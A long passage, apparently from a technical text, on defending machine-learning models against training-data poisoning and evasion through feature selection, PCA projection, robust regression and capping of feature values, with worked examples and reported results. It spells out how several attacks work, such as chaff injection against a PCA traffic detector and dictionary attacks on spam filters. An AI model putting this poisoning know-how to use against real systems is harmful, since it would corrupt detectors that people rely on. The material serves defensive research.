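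Although no selection method helped in every setting, selecting features by permutation importance reduced the accuracy lost to both attacks for all five types of model. The gains were marginal for decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. Selecting by mutual information made random forests more vulnerable.

They measure success as the accuracy lost to the attack before reduction minus the accuracy lost to it after reduction. This score can be positive even when reduction leaves the model less accurate under attack. For example, if an attack cuts accuracy from 95% to 85% before reduction and from 80% to 75% after, the score is +5 points, but the reduced model is 10 points less accurate under attack. Unlike the attack on the PDF detector, these attacks also did not target the selection step, so the results probably make selection look more effective than it is.

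### Whether hiding the training data helps

The attacker in the PDF study did about as well using a different sample of 300 files from the same source as using the real training set, so keeping the training data secret would not have protected that detector. However, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that secrecy makes a large difference for some datasets.

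The attacker wants LASSO to select a feature unrelated to the label. The attack adds examples in which that feature and the label are both 1 and every other feature is 0. Each added example raises the feature's correlation with the label, summed over all examples, by 1. LASSO selects the feature once this sum exceeds λ.

Suppose λ is 50 on this scale. An attacker needs 41 poisoned examples to push a useless feature with a chance correlation of 10 above the threshold, but only 6 if the chance correlation is 45. With thousands of useless features, a few are likely to come close to the threshold by chance. An attacker who sees the training data can find them, but one who knows only the distribution the data came from has to guess, because every useless feature is equally likely to be the vulnerable one.

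Deng and colleagues proved that this gap can be as wide as one likes. For instance, whatever the number of poisoned examples, there is a dataset with normally distributed features on which an attacker who sees the data changes LASSO's selection at least 99% of the time, while no attacker who knows only the distribution succeeds more than 1% of the time.

The gap also appeared on real data. In a lung cancer dataset with 187 smokers and 19,993 gene measurements, even an attacker who saw half the data could not identify the most vulnerable feature. On images of handwritten digits, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

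The PDF study probably came out differently because it had only 114 features for 300 files, and some keywords really are more useful than others. Another sample from the same source would reveal much the same weak points. Secrecy is therefore most useful for datasets with far more features than examples. Those are also the datasets where shortening the list of candidate features before running LASSO helps, because fewer will come close to the threshold by chance.

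An attacker who can edit existing examples, not just see them, has finer control. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, designed an attack that pushes chosen features into or out of the selection while keeping the other weights as close as possible to their original values. A defender who checks only how similar the old and new lists of selected features are overall could easily miss the attack.

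### Why small feature sets can be easier to evade

Using fewer features to defend against poisoning can make the trained model easier to evade. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and disguises a malicious input so that the trained model accepts it. For example, if a spam filter checks only a few words, a spammer can get past it by avoiding them.

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, tested how the number of words a spam filter uses affects its error on the Enron emails. They trained four types of classifier on between 5 and 1,000 words, then simulated spammers who could send a limited number of test messages and make a limited number of changes. The classifiers generally needed more words to reach their lowest error with these spammers than without them. A defender who chooses the number of words by accuracy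 without spammers adapting to the filter will therefore tend to keep too few.

The problem was worse when spammers could replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose, such as "cash" for "money", or a misspelling for the correct word. If "cash" is dropped from the list because "money" predicts spam slightly better, spammers can switch to a word the filter ignores. Li and Vorobeychik propose merging such features into one that records whether any word in the group is present, which shortens the list while still covering the substitutes. This method often beat earlier attacker-aware methods on the Enron data but did relatively poorly on another spam collection.

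Their other method sets the classifier's weights while accounting for how spammers will respond, and uses a LASSO penalty to limit the number of features. It made fewer errors than the alternatives on all three datasets. As the simulated spammers became stronger, it used more features.

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, by Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), builds the attacker into the selection criterion itself. The method chooses the set of features that maximises

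accuracy + λ × hardness of evasion

Here λ is a new trade-off setting, unrelated to the penalty above. Hardness of evasion is the average number of changes a malicious input needs before the classifier accepts it. The method adds or removes one feature at a time, as an ordinary wrapper method does, but it takes much more computation because it simulates an attack on every candidate feature set.

On spam, this method caught significantly more disguised messages than ordinary selection and lost no significant accuracy on undisguised ones. An attacker who knew the selected words and had 500 emails to practise on could still evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

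On PDFs, where the simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, the method mostly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files. That makes sense, because adding such keywords doesn't make a malicious file look harmless. These keywords may also be harder to poison, because to make one look harmless, the attacker would have to get files that contain it into the training set labeled "harmless".

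In spam filtering, resisting poisoning conflicts with resisting evasion. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes can only raise a word's spam score, and words that appear almost exclusively in spam already score near the maximum. A filter that used only those words would therefore resist the attack, but spammers could easily evade it by misspelling them.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether evenly spread weights make a classifier harder to evade, as earlier researchers had assumed. Across 200 linear classifiers, they found almost no correlation between evenness and resistance to evasion. This is a reason to test evenness before using it as a measure of security, but it doesn't refute the explanation for ridge regression's better result, because evasion and poisoning are different attacks.

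Removing features can make evasion harder or easier, depending on the attack. When Meymani and Razavi-Far added the same amount to every feature of every test input, selecting features by permutation importance reduced the damage in most cases. An attack that changes every feature gets weaker as features are removed, but a spammer who needs to change only a few words can more easily evade a filter that checks fewer of them.

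Newer selection methods also focus on altered inputs. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes a score that adds a feature's importance to its robustness, measured by how little the model's performance changes when the feature is disturbed. A useless feature can do well on robustness, because disturbing a feature the model ignores doesn't affect performance. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects features while training a neural network on deliberately disturbed inputs, which made the selection 6.3% more reproducible on a set of coloured digits. Neither result shows how well the method would work on poisoned training data.

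### A procedure for selecting features

The steps below combine these findings, although none of the studies tested them together.

1. List the candidate features. For each one, note whether an attacker can raise it, lower it or replace it with something equivalent, and which labels the attacker's examples are likely to get.
2. Merge features that an attacker could swap for one another, and drop any that are both cheap to alter and of little use.
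3. Set aside a trusted sample, and keep part of it for testing only. Examples from before the system was worth attacking are a reasonable source if someone can check their labels.
4. Rank the remaining features on the rest of the trusted sample, using permutation importance or the size of the weights in a ridge regression. If the sample is too small for a stable ranking, let an expert choose the list and use the sample to tune λ.
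5. Start with all the features and remove the lowest-ranked ones in stages. At each stage, measure accuracy on the test part of the trusted sample, both without an attack and after simulated poisoning and evasion. Stop when removing more features no longer improves accuracy under attack, or when clean accuracy has fallen as far as the application allows. Zhang and colleagues accepted a fall of one percentage point in the share of malicious inputs detected.
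6. Fix the list and train the final model on the full training set. When new data arrives, retrain the weights but don't let the list change automatically.

A defender who has to select features from suspect data can still look for signs that an attacker has corrupted the selection. The most direct check is to select features separately from the suspect data and from a trusted sample, then calculate Kuncheva's index for the two lists. The score needs a baseline, because lists from small samples differ even without an attack. If lists from two trusted samples of the same size score 0.7, then a score of 0.6 between the trusted and suspect lists isn't alarming, but 0.1 would be.

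A selected feature list that changes across resamples is another warning sign, but a stable list is little evidence that the data is clean. If 15 of 315 training files are poisoned, a random half will contain seven or eight of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 30,000. Every half may therefore produce the same corrupted list. Dividing the data by source or date is better, since an attacker may control only one supplier or have started only recently. A feature selected in only one source's data deserves a closer look.

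The defender should also examine each feature that enters or leaves the list, even if the rest of the list is stable, because the attack by Li and colleagues aims to leave the rest unchanged. If removing a handful of near-identical examples makes a new feature disappear from the list, those examples may be poison. A sudden rise in the λ that works best on the trusted sample is also suspicious. In the experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the best λ rose as the attacker added poison and then levelled off, so the defender may be able to use it to detect an attack but not to judge its size.

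## Projecting the data onto fewer directions

Dropping a feature discards everything it measures. A less drastic method is to combine all the features into a few weighted sums and train the model on those sums alone. This is called projection because each sum gives an example's position along one direction. It suits data whose features rise and fall together, such as neighbouring pixels or the traffic on connected network links.

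### Principal component analysis with two features

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data varies most. Suppose a network operator takes 100 measurements of the traffic on two links, A and B, and subtracts each link's average. The traffic on each link has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The first component is the line A = B, with a variance of 9, and the second is the line A = −B, with a variance of 1. Keeping only the first reduces two features to one but preserves 90% of the variance.

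If clean data lies close to a low-dimensional subspace (here the line A = B), a defender can discard whatever lies outside it. A measurement of A = 0 and B = 10 splits into a part on the line, (5, 5), and a residual, (−5, 5). This residual has a length of 7.1, while clean residuals have a standard deviation of 1. The defender can delete the residual from every example or reject whole examples with large residuals.

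When the data is projected onto fewer directions, an attacker can still change any feature, but only the part of the change that lies along the kept directions reaches the model. A linear model on k fixed directions has a VC dimension of k + 1, just as it does on k fixed features, so the theoretical argument for using fewer features also applies to using fewer directions.

This works only if the directions stay fixed, but PCA calculates them from the data. Suppose an attacker adds four measurements in which A is at its average and B is 15 above its own. Variance squares each distance, so one such measurement counts as much towards B's variance as 45 ordinary ones. The four measurements turn the first component from 45 to 69 degrees, towards B. A later surge on link B alone would have left 71% of its length outside the original line, but leaves only 36% outside the new one. The attacker does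 not need to control any labels, because PCA does not use them.

Computing the directions from a trusted sample prevents this, as it does for feature lists. Image compression avoids the problem too, because its directions are the same for every dataset. But a network operator has to keep recalculating the directions as traffic patterns change, which gives an attacker a chance to influence them.

### Poisoning a traffic detector

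In 2004, Lakhina and colleagues proposed a detector that used PCA to find abnormal traffic in large networks. On Abilene, an American research network with 12 access points, it took 54 link measurements every five minutes. It treated the first four principal components as normal traffic and raised an alarm when the squared length of the residual, the part of the measurements outside those components, exceeded a threshold.

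*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed how to poison this detector, and *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) followed with a fuller study. The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic along one route without raising an alarm. During the training week, the attacker sends extra traffic, or "chaff", along the same route. In a simple scheme, the attacker adds chaff only when traffic on the entry link exceeds a level α. The amount added is (traffic − α)^θ, where θ sets the strength of the attack. This makes busy periods busier, so the variance along that route grows quickly.

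Trained on clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the poisoned links by 10%, the detector missed 28%, and at 20% it was close to random guessing. Against an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, it missed 38% when chaff raised traffic by 10% and over 90% when chaff raised it by 30%. Even this attacker did best by adding chaff only to the route of the planned flood.

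Keeping more than four components did not help, as Rubinstein and colleagues had found in the earlier study. This is probably because each extra component widens the range of traffic that counts as normal.

The attacker can also increase the chaff gradually. Rubinstein and colleagues simulated several months of traffic in which the detector retrained every week after removing anything it had flagged. When chaff raised traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. It rejected only about 5% of the chaff, because each week's poisoned model made the next week's chaff look normal. They used simulated traffic because the real Abilene traffic changed too much from week to week for PCA to work consistently, so the attack worked even in conditions that favoured the detector.

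### ANTIDOTE

The replacement detector, ANTIDOTE, looks for directions with a large spread but measures spread in a way that extreme points barely affect. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the positions of the examples along a direction. The factor 1.486 makes the MAD equal the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The table applies both measures to the two-link example, assuming the clean traffic follows a bell curve.

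| Direction | Standard deviation, clean | Standard deviation, poisoned | MAD, clean | MAD, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (A = B) | 3.00 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| Link B alone | 2.24 | 3.62 | 2.24 | 2.34 |

After poisoning, link B has a larger standard deviation than the diagonal, but its MAD is still much smaller.

No formula gives the direction with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE searches for it with an existing algorithm called PCA-GRID:

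1. Centre the data on its spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples.
2. Start with one direction and compare it with a grid of directions between it and each feature in turn, keeping the one with the largest MAD.
3. Repeat with a narrower range of angles.
4. Remove the chosen direction from the data and search for the next one.

ANTIDOTE also changes the alarm threshold. The original threshold was based on the assumption that residuals follow a bell curve, but the real ones had more extreme values. With the new components, it would have been far too low and flagged a lot of normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead sets the threshold using a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates the distribution's centre and width from medians.

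Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that the PCA detector and ANTIDOTE performed similarly on clean data. With 10% chaff, the PCA detector got much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. Nelson also measured how much of each route's traffic fell outside the normal subspace. Even without poison, the PCA detector had blind spots on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, while ANTIDOTE had none there. Both detectors were somewhat weak on one route at Washington.

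This is strong evidence that a robust projection can lose very little accuracy, at least on this network. But the protection is less complete than the two-link example suggests. A median resists extreme values in up to about half the data, but an attacker can still move it by adding a little chaff to most of the measurements.

### Recovering the subspace and then fitting a regression

An attacker can also leave the subspace alone and place examples with false labels inside it, where no residual will reveal them. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, published in 2017, address both attacks for models that predict a number. They make four assumptions:

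- The n clean examples lie in a k-dimensional subspace, apart from some noise. The features don't have to be independent or follow bell curves.
- The correct label is a linear function of the features, plus random noise with standard deviation σ.
- The attacker adds γn examples with any features and labels, and knows the clean data and the training method.
- The defender knows k and a lower limit on n.

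The method first recovers the subspace by robust matrix factorisation. From all n + γn examples, it chooses the n that lie closest to some k-dimensional subspace, and keeps that subspace. When the features contain no noise, this succeeds against every attacker if

γn + M < n

where M is the largest number of clean examples that fit into a subspace with only k − 1 dimensions. If the condition fails, an attacker exists against whom no method can succeed more than half the time. The attacker takes the M clean examples and adds γn fake ones that point in a new direction. Together they form a k-dimensional set of at least n examples, which looks just as legitimate as the real one.

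For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 clean examples fit into k − 1 dimensions and only 100 need the last one. An attacker with 100 poisoned examples can replace that last direction with a false one. If the clean examples are instead spread evenly over all k dimensions, M can be as low as k − 1, and the method can tolerate almost as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

With noisy features, recovery succeeds if the clean data is closer to its true subspace than any n − γn of the clean examples are to a wrong subspace.

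The second step projects every example onto the recovered subspace and fits a trimmed regression, which minimises the sum of the n smallest squared errors and ignores the rest. If β is the true set of weights and β̂ the estimate, the expected squared difference between their predictions satisfies

E[(x·β̂ − x·β)²] ≤ 4σ² × (1 + √(1/(1 − γ)))² × log h

with probability at least 1 − c/h², where c is a constant and h is any number above 1. A larger h gives more confidence but a weaker bound. The bound is 16σ² log h without poison, about 17σ² log h at γ = 10% and 23σ² log h at γ = 50%, so it grows slowly with the amount of poison. If the labels contain no noise, the bound is zero. It does not shrink as the dataset grows, though, whereas the error of ordinary regression on clean data does.

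Searching every possible set of n examples would take far too long, so the practical version starts with a random set, fits the model, keeps the n examples that fit best, and repeats until the set stops changing. The experiments tested this version, but the guarantees cover only the full search because the faster method may settle on a wrong answer.

On artificial data with 400 examples, 400 features and a 10-dimensional subspace, the fast method identified every poisoned example when up to 190 were poisoned, while an earlier method began to fail at 20. With noise in the features, the fast method recovered the subspace fully with fewer than 120 poisoned examples.

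Liu and colleagues also tested the whole procedure on identifying malicious web domains, using 18,000 domain records with 91 features each from a large company's network. Ridge regression's accuracy fell sharply after about 4,000 poisoned examples (22%, presumably of the clean data), but the two-step method stayed almost perfectly accurate until there were more than 10,000 (55%).

Xiao and colleagues had designed the attack for penalised regression, and nothing in the study suggests that it was adapted to the trimming. An attacker who targeted the trimming might do more damage, so these percentages are best read as a comparison with ridge regression.

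### Removing the directions that carry the poison

All the methods above keep the main directions in the data and discard the rest. The opposite approach, which suits unlearnable data, removes a few directions that carry the poison. The faint alterations in such data add little variance, so PCA may not isolate them, but a classifier that uses the labels can find them easily.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, use this to recover the images in a method called orthogonal projection:

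1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images. Its weights form a matrix W, with one column for each class.
2. Apply a QR decomposition, W = QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same directions as the columns of W.
3. Replace the images X, stored as columns, with X − QQᵀX. This deletes the part of each image that lies along those directions.
4. Train the final network on the result.

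In the two-link example, if W pointed along link B, the projection would set every B value to zero. An image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) and belongs to one of ten classes, so the method removes about 10 of 3,072 dimensions. Projection works better than subtracting each class's average image, which left accuracy at about 13% on two poisons for which projection reached 88%.

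The table gives a standard network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The gap column shows the difference from 94.4%, the network's accuracy after training on clean images without projection. Adversarial training, the usual but much slower alternative, trains on images altered to be as hard as possible for the network.

| Training images | No defence (%) | Projection (%) | Gap to clean training (points) | Adversarial training (%) |
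|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4 | 90.2 | 4.2 | 87.2 |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.0 | 90.4 | 4.0 | 86.4 |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 14.5 | 90.0 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| Block patterns (LSP) | 25.8 | 88.0 | 6.4 | 86.2 |
| One altered pixel per class (OPS) | 15.4 | 87.9 | 6.4 | 11.8 |
| Four large blocks per class | 10.3 | 86.9 | 7.5 | 85.7 |
| Neural tangent attack (NTGA) | 40.8 | 82.2 | 12.2 | 84.9 |
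| Error-minimising noise, different for each image | 24.6 | 65.2 | 29.2 | 85.6 |
| One altered pixel plus error-minimising noise | 20.1 | 39.4 | 54.9 | 12.2 |
| Error-minimising noise designed to resist adversarial training | 26.9 | 25.8 | 68.5 | 87.1 |
| Error-maximising noise | 8.0 | 14.7 | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8 | 13.0 | 81.3 | 84.1 |

Projection brings accuracy above 80% for six of the eleven poisons. In the best cases, the remaining loss in accuracy is about the same as projection causes on clean images, so the poison adds almost none. Projection also works against the single-pixel poison, which adversarial training cannot handle because the change to that pixel is so large.

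The method fails completely against autoregressive noise, in which a class-specific rule generates each pixel from its neighbours. A convolutional network learns such local rules easily, but a linear classifier does not. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, it fitted only 39.6% of the training examples, compared with 53.9% for clean images and almost 100% for the other poisons. A linear classifier trained on images with autoregressive noise therefore learns mostly real content, which projection then removes while leaving the noise.

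The method can fail even when the noise has a linear pattern, because the defender sees only the noise and the image added together. Error-maximising noise on its own is perfectly separable by a linear classifier, but projection recovers little accuracy from images that contain it.

The loss of accuracy also grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method removes about 100 dimensions. Accuracy falls from 74.1% to 26.8% after training on clean images, but rises from 1.3% to 51.2% after training on images with random class patterns. This is probably because the linear classifier mostly learns the poison when images are poisoned, but can only learn real content when they are clean. A defender should therefore confirm that the images are poisoned before using this method.

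### Choosing how many directions to keep

A common rule for PCA is to keep enough components to explain a set share of the variance. Poison can change how many components this rule keeps because it adds variance. In the two-link example, the first component explains 90% of the variance before the attack and 82% after it. A defender who wanted 85% would keep one direction before the attack and both after it, so the projection would no longer remove anything.

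The number of directions is hard to choose even without an attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, studied a week of traffic from two networks and found PCA detectors difficult to tune. It is safer to compute the components from a trusted sample, or with a robust measure of spread, and then test several numbers of directions, as with the length of the feature list. The simulated attacks should include poison that tries to rotate the subspace. If a small change in the number of directions changes the results a lot, the projection is unreliable.

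PCA can also discard a rare but useful signal, because it ranks directions by variance, not usefulness. Suppose 1% of transactions are fraudulent and fraud shifts them by five standard deviations in one direction. That direction would be excellent for detecting fraud, but the shift only raises its variance from 1 to about 1.25. If the other directions have variances of 2 or more, PCA drops this one first.

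A robust method is no better at keeping such a signal, because it treats rare extreme values as suspect. The condition from Liu and colleagues also rules out a general solution. If only 200 of 10,000 clean examples use a direction and the attacker can add 300, no algorithm can reliably distinguish the real direction from a false one using the features alone. A defender who knows that a rare signal matters should keep it as a separate feature alongside the projected ones and limit its values.

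Overall accuracy can hide the loss, because misclassifying every fraudulent transaction would lower it by only one percentage point. The defender should compare error rates for each class and each important group before and after projection. The defender can also train a simple classifier on the residuals of some trusted examples and test it on the residuals of others. If it predicts the labels better than chance, the projection is discarding useful information. The defender can also inspect the trusted examples with the largest residuals. If many of them share a label, they probably depend on a direction that the projection removed. Poison cannot be the explanation, because someone has already checked these examples.

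## Capping, binning and bounding the values of each feature

Value reduction limits the size of each change an attacker can make. Removing features or directions only reduces the number of things the attacker can change, so an attacker who can influence just one word in a spam filter's list can still repeat that word 10,000 times.

### What each operation does to a hostile example

Suppose an attacker's email consists of the word "invoice" repeated 10,000 times, and legitimate emails use the word at most 20 times.

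| Operation | Effect on this email | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Clip counts at 20 | The count becomes 20 | Use the word up to 20 times |
| Reject emails with a count above 20 | The email leaves the training set | Use the word up to 20 times |
| Sort counts into bins (0, 1–2, 3–5, 6 or more) | The email lands in the top bin | Choose any of the four bins |
| Record only presence or absence | The value becomes 1 | Include the word or leave it out |
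| Limit the length of the feature vector to 10 | The value shrinks to 10 | Divide a length of 10 among many words |

An informed attacker's best move is to use the word exactly 20 times, whether the defense clips or rejects. Rejecting is stronger against a careless attacker because it removes the whole email. But it also removes any legitimate email with an unusual count, while clipping keeps that email and changes one value.

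### How far a capped value can move an average

Many models depend on the average value of a feature in each class, so a simple way to measure the influence of poisoned data is by how much it shifts that average. Suppose 970 clean emails use a word twice on average and never more than 20 times, and an attacker adds 30 emails that use it as often as the cap allows.

| Cap | Average after poisoning | Shift |
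|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 301.94 | 299.94 |
| 100 | 4.94 | 2.94 |
| 20 | 2.54 | 0.54 |

If the cap leaves the clean emails unchanged, the shift is

p × (c − m)

where p is the poison's share of the combined set (here 3%), c is the cap and m is the clean average. A cap therefore cannot remove the attacker's influence. With the cap at 20, tripling the poison's share to 9% still triples the shift, to 1.62.

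Recording only whether a word is present caps each feature's value at 1, but poisoning 3% of the training emails can still raise the share that contain a rare word from 1% to about 4%. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes exploited this effect.

All this applies to models that add or average feature values. A decision tree only compares each value with a threshold, so replacing 10,000 with 20 makes no difference unless a threshold lies between them.

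### The keyword cap in the PDF study

In their PDF study, Xiao and colleagues capped each keyword count at 20 and divided it by 20, so every feature ranged from 0 to 1. They chose this cap because it greatly restricted the attacker without reducing accuracy on clean data. They note that without a cap, an attacker could add any number of keywords and influence training arbitrarily.

It matters that the counts are capped before they are scaled. Without the cap, dividing by the largest count in the training data would have let one poisoned file with 10,000 copies of a keyword squeeze every count from 0 to 20 into the range from 0 to 0.002.

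The attack that raised LASSO's error to about 20% worked within this cap. Whenever an adjustment pushed a value outside the permitted range, the attack algorithm moved it back to the nearest permitted value and continued. Xiao and colleagues report no attack on uncapped counts, so their study explains why a cap is necessary but does not measure how much it helped.

### Limiting the whole example

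A cap on each feature still lets an attacker push every feature to its limit at once. A limit on the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values) prevents this. If a vector exceeds the limit, the defender shrinks all its values by the same factor.

For example, an email with 100 different words, each recorded as 1, has a length of 10. A dictionary attack email with 90,000 words has a length of 300. A limit of 10 leaves the ordinary email unchanged but reduces the value of each word in the attack email to 1/30. Adding 30 such attack emails to 970 clean ones would then raise the average value of a word found in 1% of the clean emails from 0.01 to about 0.011. Without the limit, the average would rise to about 0.04. The attacker can still give 100 chosen words their full value, so the limit weakens a dictionary attack much more than an attack on a few words.

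Defenders can also measure length from the centre of a class. The sphere and slab filters, which Steinhardt and colleagues used in their study, reject examples instead of shrinking them. Write μ for the average of the examples that share the label of example x, and μ′ for the average of the other class. The filters keep x only if

- sphere: ‖x − μ‖ ≤ r
- slab: |(x − μ)·(μ − μ′)| ≤ s

The sphere filter limits how far a point can be from its class centre in any direction, while the slab filter limits only the distance along the line between the two class centres.

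Suppose legitimate mail is centred at (0, 0) and spam at (4, 0). The sphere filter keeps examples within 6 of their class centre, and the slab filter keeps those within 3 of it, measured along the line between the two centres. An attacker submits an example at (−1, 0) with the label "spam". It is 5 from the spam centre, so the sphere filter keeps it, but the slab filter rejects it because all of that distance is along the line. Both filters keep a spam example at (4, 5), which is also 5 from the centre but at a right angle to the line. The slab filter is useful because, with many features, a sphere wide enough to keep the clean examples would let an attacker place an example that far towards the other class.

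Suya and colleagues tested the two filters together on linear support vector machines. They poisoned MNIST 1–7 at a higher rate because 3% had done little damage there.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Filters | Clean error (%) | Poisoned error (%) | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 3% | No | 2.9 | 34.8 | 0.01 |
| Enron, 3% | Yes | 3.2 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Dogfish, 3% | No | 0.8 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
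| Dogfish, 3% | Yes | 1.2 | 5.5 | 0.12 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | No | 1.2 | 8.9 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | Yes | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.43 |

The filters worked well on MNIST 1–7 and moderately well on Dogfish. On Enron, they raised the ratio of separability to size (Sep/Size) elevenfold but lowered the poisoned error by only six points. Narrowing the region did not help more because the classes still overlapped as much as before (Sep/SD stayed at 1.18). In the experiment with brighter pixels, MNIST 1–7 had a similar Sep/Size (0.12) but a much higher Sep/SD (6.25), and 3% poison added only 3.6 points of error.

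Even without filters, the attacker in the Enron experiments had to keep every word count between the lowest and highest values found in the clean data. A cap that no clean email exceeds therefore still allowed an error of 34.8%.

With no poison, the filters doubled the error on MNIST 1–7, from 1.2% to 2.4%. With 3% poison, the error without filters was 3.6%, so the filters could have lowered it by at most 1.2 points. They are worth using on this dataset only if the defender expects a fairly large attack.

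*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) dismisses both filters as not viable because they failed on the IMDB film reviews. This conclusion is too broad, given the results on digits, but the IMDB failure is a good reason to test the filters on the intended data before using them.

### Bounding the label in regression

A spam filter's labels can take only two values, but in regression, where a model predicts a number, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) points out that the attacker can choose the label's value too. Suppose 970 houses sell for an average of 300,000 euros and an attacker adds 30 false sales at 100 million each. The average rises to about 3.3 million. If the defender caps prices at 2 million, the average rises only to 351,000.

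An enormous label can do great damage to a linear regression even when the features are capped, because the regression calculates its weights partly from the product of each feature and the label. In the model that Halder and colleagues studied, the poisoned examples have features as small as the smallest clean ones, and all the damage comes from the label. Their method therefore caps the product of features and label as well as the features.

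*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an older attack that moves each feature to an end of its permitted range, checks the model's prediction and sets the label to the end of its range opposite the prediction. Rejecting extreme values can catch such examples, but it misses poisoned examples with less extreme values.

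A single cap on the label also misses prices that are plausible in general but absurd for a particular home. A limit on price per square metre would catch a small flat listed at 2 million, even though the price is under the cap.

### Where to set the limit

Domain rules are the safest source of limits because no training example can change them. A percentage cannot exceed 100, and a pixel has a fixed maximum. Rules can also cover several columns at once, as when a table stores a customer's region in yes/no columns, exactly one of which must be "yes". *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) notes that a trigger is easier to detect if it breaks this rule.

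Domain rules are often loose, and attackers can obey them. *CatBack* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on tabular data that clips the values in each poisoned row before adding it to the training set, so a range check is unlikely to catch it.

A trusted sample usually gives a tighter limit. The defender might cap each feature at its 99th percentile in the sample, the value that only 1% of examples exceed. In a sample of 500, only five examples lie above that point, so the limit may be quite inaccurate. A lower percentile is more stable but clips more legitimate values.

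Percentiles of the suspect data are riskier. In the earlier example, 30 of the 1,000 emails were poisoned. If the defender caps counts at the 99th percentile, the ten emails above the cap are all poisoned, and so are the next 20, so the attacker decides where the cap goes. At the 95th percentile, the 50 highest counts include at least 20 clean emails, so the cap cannot rise above roughly the 98th percentile of the clean data. In general, if a share a of the data lies above the cap and a smaller share p is poisoned, the attacker can reduce the share of clean data above the cap only to

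(a − p) / (1 − p)

If a is smaller than p, the attacker can push the cap as high as the domain rules allow.

Limits based on the average and standard deviation are worse. Suppose a word's counts in clean emails have an average and standard deviation of 2. A limit three standard deviations above the average would be 8. One poisoned email that uses the word 10,000 times can raise that limit to about 960. The defender would then reject that email but accept others that use the word hundreds of times.

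Equal-width bins have the same weakness. If the defender divides the range from 0 to the highest count into ten equal bins, a single poisoned email with a count of 10,000 makes each bin 1,000 wide. Every clean email then lands in the first bin, which makes the feature useless. Bins that each hold a tenth of the emails are much safer. Thirty poisoned emails with the highest counts would move the lower boundary of the highest bin only from the top 10% of clean emails to the top 7%.

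The sphere and slab filters also depend on accurate class centres. With 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues found errors of at most 4% on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish when the filters used the true centres. When the filters calculated the centres from the poisoned data, the error rose to 40% on MNIST 1–7 and 22% on Dogfish. The poison moved the centres and rotated the line between them, so the filters accepted examples far outside the original limits. With 5% poison or less, the filters still protected both datasets.

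The width of these filters is a separate choice. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) sets it so that the filter discards a chosen share of each class, such as 5%. At that setting, the filter would discard 50 examples from a class of 1,000. At least 20 of them would be clean if the class contained 30 poisoned examples, and all 50 would be clean if it contained none.

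### Caps that are too loose or too tight

Suppose legitimate emails use the word "free" one to three times, twice on average, and spam emails use it six to twelve times. The last column gives the most that 3% poison could raise or lower the average for legitimate mail.

| Cap | Legitimate mail | Spam | Does the count separate them? | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1–3 | 6–12 | Yes | 300 |
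| 12 | 1–3 | 6–12 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1–3 | 6 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 3 | Partly | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 0.03 |

A cap of 10,000 does not help. Lowering it to 12 removes almost all of the attacker's influence without reducing accuracy, and lowering it to 6 helps a little more. Caps below 6 add very little protection, and the classes begin to merge. A cap of 1 gives the smallest shift in the table, but only because the feature no longer carries any information.

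Real features rarely have such a clear gap, so lowering the cap to limit the poison also clips more clean values. In the analysis by Halder and colleagues, the error from clipping clean values shrinks as τ^(−β) when the cap τ rises, while the error from poison grows as ε × τ^γ, where ε is the poisoning rate. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)).

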